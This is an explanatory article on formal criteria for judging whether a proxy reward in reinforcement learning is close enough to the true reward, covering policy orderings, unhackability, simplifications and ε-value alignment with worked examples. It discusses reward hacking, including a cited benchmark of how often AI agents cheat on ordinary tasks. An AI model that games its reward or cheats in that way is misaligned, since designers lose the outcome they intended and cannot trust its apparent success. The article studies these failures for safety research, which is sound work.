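# When Is an Objective Aligned Enough? Order-Based and Size-Based Formal Criteria

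## Proxy rewards, policies and the question of "aligned enough"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers try to choose the reward so that collecting it amounts to doing the task well, but they rarely manage this exactly. The agent then optimises a proxy reward (or proxy), a stand-in for the true reward, which is the function that would express what the designers want. AI safety researchers have proposed several formal criteria for deciding when a proxy is close enough to the true reward to be acceptable to optimise. These criteria compare different things, so a proxy may pass one and fail another.

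### Markov decision processes, policies and regret

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Most of the theory also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions.

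A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy may choose at random. An agent that follows a policy π collects a sequence of rewards, and its return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Since the same policy can lead to different events, theorists compare policies by expected return, J(π), the average return over all possible outcomes. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy ordering of a reward function.

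Regret is the true return that an agent loses by following one policy instead of a better one, usually the best available. Its size depends on the units of reward, so doubling every reward doubles every regret. Normalised regret removes this dependence by dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst achievable true return, so the best policy scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a policy can fall short of the best and still leave people better off than with no agent at all. Regret alone, in either form, therefore cannot distinguish a missed benefit from actual harm.

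### Why designers optimise a proxy

Writing a reward function that fully captures a real task is very hard. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) conclude that in practice it is often better to treat the reward function as a proxy for the objective than as the objective itself. (Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Designers commonly write proxies by hand or use an algorithm to infer them from human feedback, which may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context (*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, 2026). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes inferred proxies as a lossy compression of human values into something much simpler.

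The difficulty remains when the reward is learned from feedback. Karwowski and colleagues note that a learned reward function can be accurate on the behaviour that produced its training data and still lead the agent to act in unintended ways, because optimisation moves the agent towards behaviour the data did not cover.

The resulting failure, in which the agent does well by the proxy and poorly by the true reward, is called reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) recall a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. They also cite an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Current systems still show similar behaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark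 of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the models added in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. The benchmark doesn't examine the rewards behind this behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about the proxies the developers used.

Asking how close a proxy is to the true reward assumes that a true reward exists, even if nobody has written it down. Marklund and colleagues make this assumption explicit by modeling a designer who could specify their own preferences given enough time, and who is uncertain about them only because they have not yet done so. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars doubt a reward function can encode human values at all, but the formal criteria do not address that doubt.

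### Visit counts and the shape of the set of policies

A change of variables makes it tractable to compare two reward functions over every possible policy, even though there are infinitely many stochastic policies. For each state s and action a, let F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes a in s, where an occurrence at step t counts as γᵗ. These numbers are the policy's visit counts, and together they form its occupancy measure. If γ = 0.9 and the agent takes the same action in the same state at every step, the visit count for that state and action is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

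Each time the agent takes action a in state s at step t, it adds γᵗR(s, a) to the return. Collecting all the terms that belong to the same state and action, and taking the average over what might happen, gives

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Expected return is therefore the inner product of two lists of numbers, the rewards and the visit counts. The environment and the policy determine the visit counts, and the reward function enters only as a set of fixed weights. In other words, J is linear in the visit counts.

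Expected return is not in general linear in the policy's action probabilities, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out when making the same change of variables. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hallway in which an agent can go left or right. Suppose a reward lies two cells to the left. An agent that tosses a coin once and keeps to that direction reaches the reward in two steps half of the time, while an agent that tosses the coin at every step does so only a quarter of the time. Averaging the action probabilities of "always left" and "always right" produces the second agent, whereas averaging their visit counts produces the first, whose expected return is exactly midway between those of the two policies.

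The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents, such as a triangle or a cube. Karwowski and colleagues show that this polytope is the convex hull of the finitely many points that correspond to deterministic policies, which means that every other policy's point is a weighted average of those points. The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The factor is |A| − 1 because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the last one is determined by the others. Dividing an action's visit count in a state by the total for that state gives the probability of that action, so the visit counts determine the policy in every state that the agent visits.

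Each reward function defines a direction across the polytope. Expected return rises at a constant rate in that direction and does not change at right angles to it. Optimising a reward means moving as far as possible in its direction. A corner is always among the farthest points, and corners correspond to deterministic policies, so at least one of the best policies is deterministic. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the direction, and neither does adding the same constant to all of them, since this changes every policy's return equally. A proxy can therefore assign very different numbers from the true reward and still rank all policies in the same way. The two rewards conflict when their directions differ, and how much that matters depends on where the corners lie.

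### Ordinal and cardinal criteria

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards the robot with 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic is better than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen under the proxy (1 against 0) but worse under the true reward (1 against 2). This pair of policies is a reversal, because the proxy and the true reward rank them in strictly opposite orders. A robot that maximises the proxy may clean only the attic, which yields a true return of 1 when 3 was possible. The regret, or lost true return, is then 2. The normalised regret is two thirds, because the worst robot cleans nothing and gets a true return of 0.

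An ordinal criterion depends only on which of two policies ranks higher, while a cardinal criterion depends on how much value the agent loses. Under an ordinal criterion, swapping two policies with true returns of 100 and 99.9 is the same kind of error as swapping policies with returns of 100 and 0. Under a cardinal criterion, the first swap can be negligible, and even a thoroughly scrambled ranking of mediocre policies may be acceptable as long as the agent ends up with a good policy.

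The case for looking at order begins with how training works. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean a search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy return. The search may stop well short of the best policy, and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through. If the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, no step that raises the proxy return can lower the true return, whatever path the search takes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) takes a similar position on a related problem, in which the agent has the right reward but a faulty model of how its environment responds. Earlier theory on that problem bounded the error from planning with the faulty model, which is a cardinal guarantee. The paper contends that the natural notion of safety is ordinal and should cover the entire set of policies.

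Marklund and colleagues object that the existence of a reversal does not show whether the policy the agent learns will be beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic. The objection is fair, because a reversal may involve two policies that the search never reaches, or two that differ only slightly. Cardinal criteria measure the size of the damage, but they also require someone to fix the units, choose a baseline for the loss, and specify which policy the agent will end up with.

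The phrase "aligned enough" comes from Skalse and colleagues' comparison of their work with earlier approaches. Previous authors had treated two reward functions as equivalent if they ordered policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues use a weaker condition. They call two reward functions unhackable if the functions never rank two policies from a stated set in opposite orders, though one function may rate two policies as equal when the other does not. They describe this as one notion of being "aligned enough". Another is ε-value alignment, from *Value Alignment Verification* by Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), which requires a policy's true value to be within ε of the best in every state. Skalse and colleagues note that "neither notion implies the other".

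The remark compares properties of different things. Unhackability is a property of a pair of reward functions, so one can ask about it before any training has taken place. Brown and colleagues wanted a test for agents that have already learned how to behave, and ε-value alignment is accordingly a property of a finished policy, whatever reward produced it. To compare the two, one must specify which policies the agent may choose from and which of them will result from optimising the proxy.

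### Three proxies for one true reward

A very small environment is enough to make the criteria come apart. It has a single state and three options, x, y and z, each of which leads straight back to that state. A policy is then just three probabilities that add up to one. For a case like this, where neither rewards nor policies depend on the state, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the expected return as

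J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ R(a) · π(a),

where π(a) is the probability of option a. With γ = 0.9, always choosing an option worth 10 earns an expected return of 100. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for all policies, so it is convenient to divide it out and read returns as averages per step. Authors often normalise visit counts in the same way, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does, so that they become relative frequencies. On this scale, always choosing an option worth 10 simply earns 10.

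The true reward and three candidate proxies are as follows.

| Option | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Proxy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| y | 9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The best achievable true return is 10 and the worst is 0. Always choosing y has a regret of 1 and a normalised regret of 0.1. Stochastic policies earn weighted averages. For example, a policy that tosses a fair coin between x and y at every step has a true return of 9.5, and it scores 9.5 by proxies A and C and 5.5 by proxy B.

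With one state and three actions, the polytope is a two-dimensional triangle whose corners are the policies "always x", "always y" and "always z". The true reward rises from the z corner towards the opposite side, tilted slightly towards x. Proxy A rises towards the same side but tilts towards y. Proxy B rises towards x and gives y barely more reward than z. Proxy C matches the true reward exactly on x and y but gives its highest value to z, which the designers consider worthless.

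Suppose that the designers have to train the agent on one of these proxies. Which of them, if any, is good enough?

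## Criteria that preserve the order of policies

The strictest criterion requires the proxy to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, including ties. Two reward functions that meet this criterion are called equivalent. To describe all the changes to a reward function that preserve the ordering, we need a reward that also depends on the next state, so we write R(s, a, s′) for the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′.

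### Changes that leave the order intact

The simplest of these changes is scaling by a positive factor, such as counting in cents instead of euros. A negative factor would reverse the ranking.

Another harmless change is redistribution over next states, which covers every change to the reward that preserves its average for each state and action. Expected return depends only on these averages. Suppose that an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 4 for either room averages 4, as does a reward of 8 for the first room and 0 for the second. This equality holds only for the given environment. If the probability of reaching the first room rose to 0.6, the second scheme would average 4.8, while the first would still average 4.

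Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, let the designer choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add a term to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole run, every other potential is added once and subtracted once, so the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) explains that this preserves the order of policies because the policy does not affect where the agent starts. The paper also uses shaping to search among equivalent reward functions for ones that are easier to interpret.

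In a corridor with a start, a midpoint and a goal, reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the midpoint has a potential of 5 and the other two cells have a potential of 0, the step to the midpoint earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the step to the goal earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. An agent that walks back from the midpoint to the start loses 5, or 4.5 after discounting, which cancels the 4.5 it earned by reaching the midpoint.

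If a designer instead added a bonus of 4.5 for reaching the midpoint, with no charge for leaving it, walking straight to the goal would earn 13.5. Shuttling between the start and the midpoint forever would earn more, 4.5 + 0.81 × 4.5 + …, or about 23.7. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to added rewards that do not come from a potential.

Shaping helps in practice because agents often need frequent rewards to discover a distant goal. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes an experiment in which the gap between proxy and true reward is known by design. The experiment adds shaping rewards for the agent's position to speed up learning. Because these rewards come from a potential function, they don't add a second source of divergence between the proxy and true rewards.

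### Why no other change works

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the list is complete. Two reward functions order all policies in the same way if and only if some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of potential shaping. With γ = 0.9, for example, a potential of −10 in every state adds −9 + 10 = 1 to each reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that if two reward functions order policies in the same way for one starting distribution, they do so for all starting distributions, provided that the agent can reach every state.

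Counting dimensions shows that redistribution, shaping and positive scaling are the only changes to a reward function that preserve the order of policies. Once redistribution has reduced each reward to its average R(s, a), a reward function is a list of |S||A| numbers. The polytope of visit counts has only |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, so there are |S| independent directions in which a reward can change without affecting any comparison between policies. Shaping covers all of these directions, because a potential has one number for each state and, when γ is below 1, every non-zero potential changes the reward. In the remaining directions, which lie along the polytope, two reward functions give the same order only if they differ by a positive factor.

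In the one-state environment with options x, y and z, shaping can only add a constant, so the reward functions equivalent to the true reward (10, 9, 0) are its rescaled and shifted copies, such as (21, 19, 1). In every copy, the ratio of x's lead over y to its lead over z is one tenth. This ratio is nine tenths under proxy B, (10, 1, 0), and negative under proxies A and C, so none of the three proxies is equivalent to the true reward.

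### Sharing only the best policies

A designer might care only that the proxy has the same optimal policies as the true reward, which is a much weaker requirement. Skalse and Abate describe all the changes to the reward that satisfy it. One may choose any new value ψ(s) for each state s and then adjust the rewards freely, as long as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state equals ψ(s) for each action that was optimal in s and is less than ψ(s) for every other action.

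With a single state, γ = 0.9 and ψ = 100, this means that the reward for x must be 10, while the rewards for y and z can be anything below 10. Proxy B qualifies, but so does the reward function (10, −500, 9.9). An agent that optimised this second function almost perfectly could settle on z, with a proxy reward of 9.9 and a true reward of 0. Agreement about the best policies therefore protects the designer only if the agent finds one of them.

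Ng and colleagues stated their theorem for optimal policies, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that they also observed that it extends easily to all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows why the two versions coincide for an added term F that has to work with every possible reward. If adding F never changes which policies are optimal, this must hold even when the original reward is zero everywhere. All policies are optimal under that reward, so they must all be optimal under F alone. F therefore gives every policy the same return, and adding it to any reward leaves the order of policies unchanged. The two criteria can differ only when the designer tailors the change to one particular reward.

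### Unhackable rewards and simplifications

Equivalence rules out even a proxy that merely ignores a distinction between two policies. Unhackability permits this. Skalse and colleagues define two reward functions as hackable relative to an environment and a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the functions are unhackable. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return. A trivial function is unhackable with respect to every other reward function because it never ranks one policy above another, but it is useless for training. Unhackability is therefore not transitive, because two reward functions with opposite orderings are each unhackable with respect to a trivial one but hackable with respect to each other.

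A simplification is a special case in which the proxy never reverses a strict preference of the true reward, keeps all of the true reward's ties, and adds at least one new tie.

The house-cleaning robot example shows how delicate these conditions are. The robot can clean any subset of three rooms, so it has eight deterministic policies, and a policy's return is the total value of the rooms it cleans. Skalse and colleagues compare the following cases, with values given in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

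| True values | Proxy values | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom against kitchen |

In the first case, a proxy that leaves out one room is unhackable, but one that leaves out two is hackable. A proxy that rounds the values to 1 is unhackable unless the kitchen is worth more than the other rooms combined. The proxy in the third row is a simplification. The proxy in the first row is unhackable but is not a simplification, because the owner values a clean attic and a clean kitchen equally and the proxy does not.

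Omitting a detail that matters less than each remaining detail can still change the order of policies if the remaining details differ in value. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, something close to the claim that such omissions are safe. Suppose that the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 0.9, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. Cleaning the bedroom is then worth more than cleaning the attic and the kitchen under the proxy (1.5 against 1) but less under the true reward (1.5 against 1.9). For this robot, Skalse and colleagues find no simpler safeguard than checking all pairs of sets of rooms.

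A designer also cannot choose freely which distinctions to drop. Suppose that the owner does not care about the attic as long as the other two rooms are clean. Cleaning all three rooms and cleaning only those two have equal value under the proxy only if the attic is valued at 0, and the attic then makes no difference to the proxy's value in any other situation either. If the eight policies are the corners of a cube, this simplification flattens the cube into a square, leaving only four distinct policies.

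### Why unhackability collapses into equivalence

The third row of the table is safe only because the robot cannot randomise. Suppose it can clean both the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise do nothing. This policy has a proxy return of 1.2 and a true return of 1.5. Cleaning only the kitchen has a lower proxy return, 1, but a higher true return, 2, so allowing the random policy creates a reversal.

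Proxy B fails in the same way, although it ranks the three options correctly. A policy that chooses x 20% of the time and z 80% of the time has a return of 2 under both reward functions. Always choosing y has a return of 1 under proxy B and 9 under the true reward, so proxy B misorders these two policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. Any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set are equivalent on it.

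The proof first translates policies into visit counts. Near a policy that gives every action some probability, this translation is continuous and reversible, so the neighbourhood of similar policies becomes a small solid region inside the polytope. The proof then takes a point in the middle of this region and considers all points with the same return under the first reward function. These points form a flat surface because return is linear in visit counts. The proof does the same for the second reward function.

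If the two surfaces cross, they divide the region into four wedges. In one wedge, the first return is higher than at the middle point and the second is lower, so any policy there forms a reversal with the middle policy. Unhackability therefore requires the surfaces to coincide. Both returns must also rise towards the same side, because otherwise every step across the surface would be a reversal. Since the returns are linear, their surfaces of equal return are parallel throughout the polytope, so the two reward functions agree on every comparison, including ties, both inside and outside the small region.

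*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives another proof, which works directly with action probabilities. If some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, then small steps in that direction and the opposite direction produce two policies that form a reversal. Reversals are therefore avoidable only if the two returns increase most steeply in the same direction at every policy. The paper shows that if these directions agree on a small open set of policies, they agree at all policies, and the two returns order policies identically. Unlike the first proof, this one does not require both returns to be linear in the same visit counts, so it also covers faulty models of the environment, in which a policy's visit counts can differ from those in reality.

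Skalse and colleagues examine two restrictions meant to exclude policies that training would never produce. The first keeps only ε-suboptimal policies, whose return is within ε of the best. The second keeps only δ-deterministic policies, which in every state give some action a probability of at least δ. The theorem still applies to both sets whenever ε is above 0 and δ is below 1, because both then contain open sets.

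A pair of policies for proxy B illustrates the point:

| Policy | Return under proxy B | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 95% x, 5% z | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| 94% x, 6% y | 9.46 | 9.94 |

Both policies choose x at least 94% of the time and are within 0.6 of the best under either reward function, but the two reward functions rank them in opposite orders. Replacing 5% and 6% with 0.5% and 0.6% brings both policies ten times closer to "always x" without changing either ranking. The difference between them under the true reward function shrinks from 0.44 to 0.044, but the definition of unhackability does not depend on the size of that difference.

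Skalse and colleagues draw a discouraging conclusion for designers who want to reward an agent for a narrow task without spelling out human values in general. If the narrow reward is the proxy and the broader values are the true reward, the theorem implies that the pair is hackable unless the two reward functions order policies identically or one of them is trivial.

### What an order over mixtures reveals about size

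A criterion concerned only with order rejects proxy B, even though B puts the three options in the right order, because an order over all mixtures contains information about size. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used this fact to put the measurement of utility on a formal footing. One can measure how good y is compared with x and z by finding the gamble between x and z that is exactly as good as y. Under the true reward, that gamble has a 90% chance of x, while under proxy B it has a 10% chance. They showed that a person whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, and that these preferences fix the utilities up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

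Expected return has the same structure, and Skalse and colleagues use in effect the same construction in a short proof for policies that may depend on the past. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Tossing a biased coin once at the start to choose between these two can produce a policy of any quality in between. Under each reward function, any other policy therefore has the same expected return as some coin toss. If the probability of choosing the best policy differs between the two matching tosses, a toss with a probability halfway between them is worse than the policy under one reward function and better under the other, which unhackability rules out. For option y, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the halfway toss is an even mixture of x and z, which scores 5 against y's 9 under the true reward and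 5 against y's 1 under proxy B. The two probabilities must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two reward functions order all policies identically.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* mentions the connection in passing when it calls positive linear transformation "familiar from utility theory". When the agent can randomise freely among its options, a proxy that orders them correctly also gets the relative sizes of the differences in value right, and it assigns every policy the same normalised regret as the true reward does. The ordering leaves only the unit and the zero point open. An ordinal criterion fixes the order without also fixing these relative sizes only when the set of policies is too sparse for such randomisation.

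### Finite sets of policies

A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so they form a sparse set of this kind. On the three deterministic policies of the running example, proxy B is equivalent to the true reward. Proxy A still has a reversal because it swaps x and y. Proxy C ranks z above both x and y.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, on finite sets of policies, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its own negative, which ranks the policies in reverse. Returns change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before they swap places. The reward function at the first new tie is the proxy, provided that it does not tie all the policies. In the running example, raising the value of y from 9 leads first to (10, 10, 0), which is unhackable, and only then to rewards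 that swap x and y, as proxy A does.

The original theorem required only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, published in 2026, points out that this is not enough. If all the visit counts lie on one line, a reward function can only rank the policies in one direction along the line, in the other direction, or all as ties. Any non-trivial proxy is then either equivalent or hackable. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, so the theorem fails for every set of two.

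The gap in the proof concerns the path from the reward to its negative. If the policies all lie on a line, the trivial rewards divide the space of reward functions in two, so every such path must pass through them. If three of the policies do not lie on a line, the set of trivial rewards has at least two fewer dimensions than the whole space, so a path can go around it, as it can go around a pole in a room. The paper treats the omission as minor, which is fair because almost any realistic set of policies meets the corrected condition.

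A simplification is harder to obtain, because it must keep every tie in the true reward. Skalse and colleagues provide a test:

1. Group the policies by true return, so that each group contains the policies that are tied with one another.
2. Within each group, take the differences between the policies' visit counts.
3. Count the independent directions among all these differences together.

A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when this count is at least two below the dimension of the whole set of visit counts. A simplification must keep the existing ties, so it cannot vary along the directions counted. If only one other dimension remains, the designer can only rescale the true reward, so creating a new tie requires at least one more.

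The three options in the running example form a triangle, which has dimension 2. The true reward has no ties, so the count is 0 and a simplification exists. If the true reward were (10, 10, 0), the count would be 1 and the test would correctly rule out a simplification, because any further tie would make all three options equal. The test is correct only if "dimension" means the dimension of the smallest flat region containing the points, so that points on one line have dimension 1. Skalse and colleagues instead count linearly independent vectors, which gives 2 for a pair of policies and wrongly implies that a pair with different returns has a non-trivial simplification.

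They also work through an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, one leading to each state. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ = 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to 0, always go to 1, stay in the current state, and switch every time. Four policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but reward functions can produce only 12 of these rankings.

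The visit counts of the four policies lie in a plane, and the ranking changes only when the direction of the reward becomes perpendicular to a line that joins two of them. There are six such lines, and the direction becomes perpendicular to each of them twice in a full turn, which produces 12 rankings. The other rankings are impossible because a policy's expected reward is linear in its visit counts. For example, an even mixture of "go to 0" and "go to 1" has the same visit counts as a mixture of 75% "stay" and 25% "switch", so no reward function can rank both "stay" and "switch" above both of the others.

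Even with four policies, a designer cannot freely choose which distinctions the proxy ignores, because only some ties are available within a possible ranking. Take the ranking, from worst to best, "go to 0", "stay", "go to 1", "switch". Skalse and colleagues give a reward function that ties the lowest two: staying in state 0 earns 0, moving from 0 to 1 earns 3, moving back earns 2, and staying in state 1 earns 1. The four returns are then 1, 1, 3 and 5. No reward function can tie the middle two without reversing another pair, unless it makes all four equal.

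The range of unhackable proxies also narrows as a finite set of policies becomes finer. If the values of x and z stay at 10 and 0 and the agent has only the three deterministic policies, the proxy is unhackable for any value of y from 0 to 10. If the agent can also choose probabilities in steps of 10%, y must lie between about 8.89 and 10. With steps of 1%, it must lie between about 8.99 and 9.01. The existence theorem therefore offers little practical reassurance about policies stored on a computer, which belong to a finite but very fine set.

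For infinite sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give only examples. Suppose the agent can choose x or any mixture of y and z. The proxy (10, 0, 0) is then a simplification of the true reward, because it only ignores differences among the mixtures. If mixtures of x and z are also available, the proxy again reverses some comparisons. A mixture of 20% x and 80% z beats y 2 to 0 under the proxy but loses 2 to 9 under the true reward.

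### Is the definition too strict?

Proxy A reverses the order of x and y, whose true values differ by 1, while proxy C reverses the order of x and z, whose true values differ by 10. The definition classifies both proxies as hackable and does not distinguish between them. Marklund and colleagues' objection that hackability does not show how well the resulting policy performs applies here. Since nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable once the agent can randomise, the classification cannot help a designer choose between them.

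Skalse and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They call their definition "arguably too strict" but defend it as a starting point for theory, and add that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. Their main concern is that the definition is symmetric. A policy with low proxy return and high true return counts against the proxy just as much as one with high proxy return and low true return, although an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to find the first kind of policy if it requires complex behaviour. For example, they consider an agent that is learning to wash dishes unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

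They make an exception for simple behaviours with low proxy return and high true return. An agent may find these early in training, when the proxy and the true reward are still rising together, and the designers may come to trust the proxy because of the good results. Further optimisation then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Whether a reversal is harmless therefore depends partly on when in training the agent encounters it, as well as on its size.

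The paper suggests two ways to relax the definition. The first is to ignore reversals in which the true returns differ by no more than some ε, an approach that later work has developed for faulty world models. With ε = 2, for example, proxy A would pass, but proxies B and C would fail. Proxy B would fail because its reversal between y and the mixture of x and z involves a true difference of 7, even though the policy that maximises proxy B is the best one available. The second way is to measure how many policies the proxy misorders, weighted by the probability that training will encounter them. This would distinguish proxy B from proxy C, but it requires a model of how training searches the set of policies, which the original definition was designed to avoid.

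## Criteria that bound the value lost

Brown and colleagues state their cardinal criterion, ε-value alignment, in terms of what a policy earns from each state. Let V(π, s) be the expected true return of a policy π that starts in state s, and let V*(s) be the highest return that any policy can achieve from there. The policy is ε-value aligned if

V*(s) − V(π, s) ≤ ε for every state s.

In the running example, which has only one state, an agent that optimises proxy A always chooses y and loses 1 per step. An agent that optimises proxy B chooses x and loses nothing, and one that optimises proxy C chooses z and loses 10. All three proxies fail the unhackability criterion, but here proxy B passes for any ε, proxy A passes if ε is at least 1, and proxy C passes only if ε is at least 10, a tolerance that every policy meets.

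### Every state or the average state

With several states, a designer could instead bound the regret, which is the average loss over starting states. A bound in every state implies the same bound on average, but the converse is false. For example, if an agent loses 500 in one of a thousand equally likely starting states and nothing in the others, its average loss is 0.5.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a similar problem with two self-driving models trained to imitate people. One predicts human steering on wide roads slightly better, while the other responds better to rare hazards. The first model has the lower average imitation loss because hazards are rare, although it is far more dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single average with many separate requirements, each with its own situations and threshold, so that better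 steering on wide roads cannot make up for a failure to avoid hazards. ε-value alignment goes further and applies one threshold to every state.

The criterion can be too strict, because it also covers states that the policy would never enter. A robot that always avoids the stairs still fails if it would act badly after being placed on the top step. Failing the robot is sensible if people or accidents can put it there, but needlessly harsh otherwise.

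Setting ε to 0 gives exact value alignment. Brown and colleagues call an agent rational if it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function R′. Such an agent is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under the true reward. A policy that is optimal under the true reward need not be optimal under R′. If the true reward were (10, 10, 0), an agent with the reward (10, 9, 0) would always choose x, which is optimal under the true reward. If the two rewards were swapped, the agent would be indifferent between x and y and might choose y, at a loss of 1. An all-zero reward fails for the same reason, since it makes every policy optimal, including ones that are worse than the human's best policy.

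### From small reward errors to small losses

Designers rarely get a reward exactly right, so they need to know how large an error they can tolerate. Brown and colleagues prove that a rational agent is ε-value aligned if its reward differs from the true reward by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state.

Let d be the largest difference between the true and proxy rewards. Over a whole run, a policy's true and proxy returns differ by at most d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the proxy undervalues the truly best policy and overvalues the agent's policy, each by this amount. Under the proxy, the agent's policy scores at least as high as the truly best policy, so its true return falls short by at most 2d/(1 − γ). This is no more than ε when d is at most ε(1 − γ)/2. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024), a study of how much data an agent needs to plan well,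 uses a similar lemma with the same factor 1/(1 − γ).

For a tolerated loss of 1, the permitted error d is 0.05 when γ = 0.9, 0.005 when γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 when γ = 0.999. Part of this shrinkage reflects the scale on which loss is measured. If the agent earns rewards at every step, its returns also grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and its loss per step never exceeds 2d. The smaller limit is a real restriction when a task gives only one reward, as in a corridor where reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the run. The available reward then stays at 10 however close γ is to 1, while small errors can add up for as long as the agent delays reaching the goal.

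Proxy A differs from the true reward by at most 1, so the bound allows a loss of 2 per step, and the actual loss is 1. The bound cannot be tightened in general, because with true rewards of (10, 8, 0) and proxy rewards of (9, 9, 0), an agent that breaks the tie in favour of y loses exactly 2. Proxy B undervalues y by 8, so the bound allows a loss of 16, which is more than the agent could lose. Yet optimising proxy B loses nothing, because the error affects only an option that the agent rightly rejects. Small errors are therefore sufficient for a small loss but not necessary.

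A proxy reward with small errors also limits the loss from imperfect training. If the agent's proxy return is η below the best possible, the same argument bounds its true loss by 2d/(1 − γ) + η. Exact alignment gives no such guarantee. Under the reward (10, −500, 9.9), for example, a nearly optimal agent could choose z.

### Testing a finished agent

Brown and colleagues wanted a "driver's test", a short list of questions that would separate aligned agents from misaligned ones. They define the aligned reward set as all reward functions whose optimal policies are also optimal under the true reward. To test whether an agent's reward belongs to this set, they assume that the human and the agent both value states by a weighted sum of the same known features, such as the colour of a cell in a grid.

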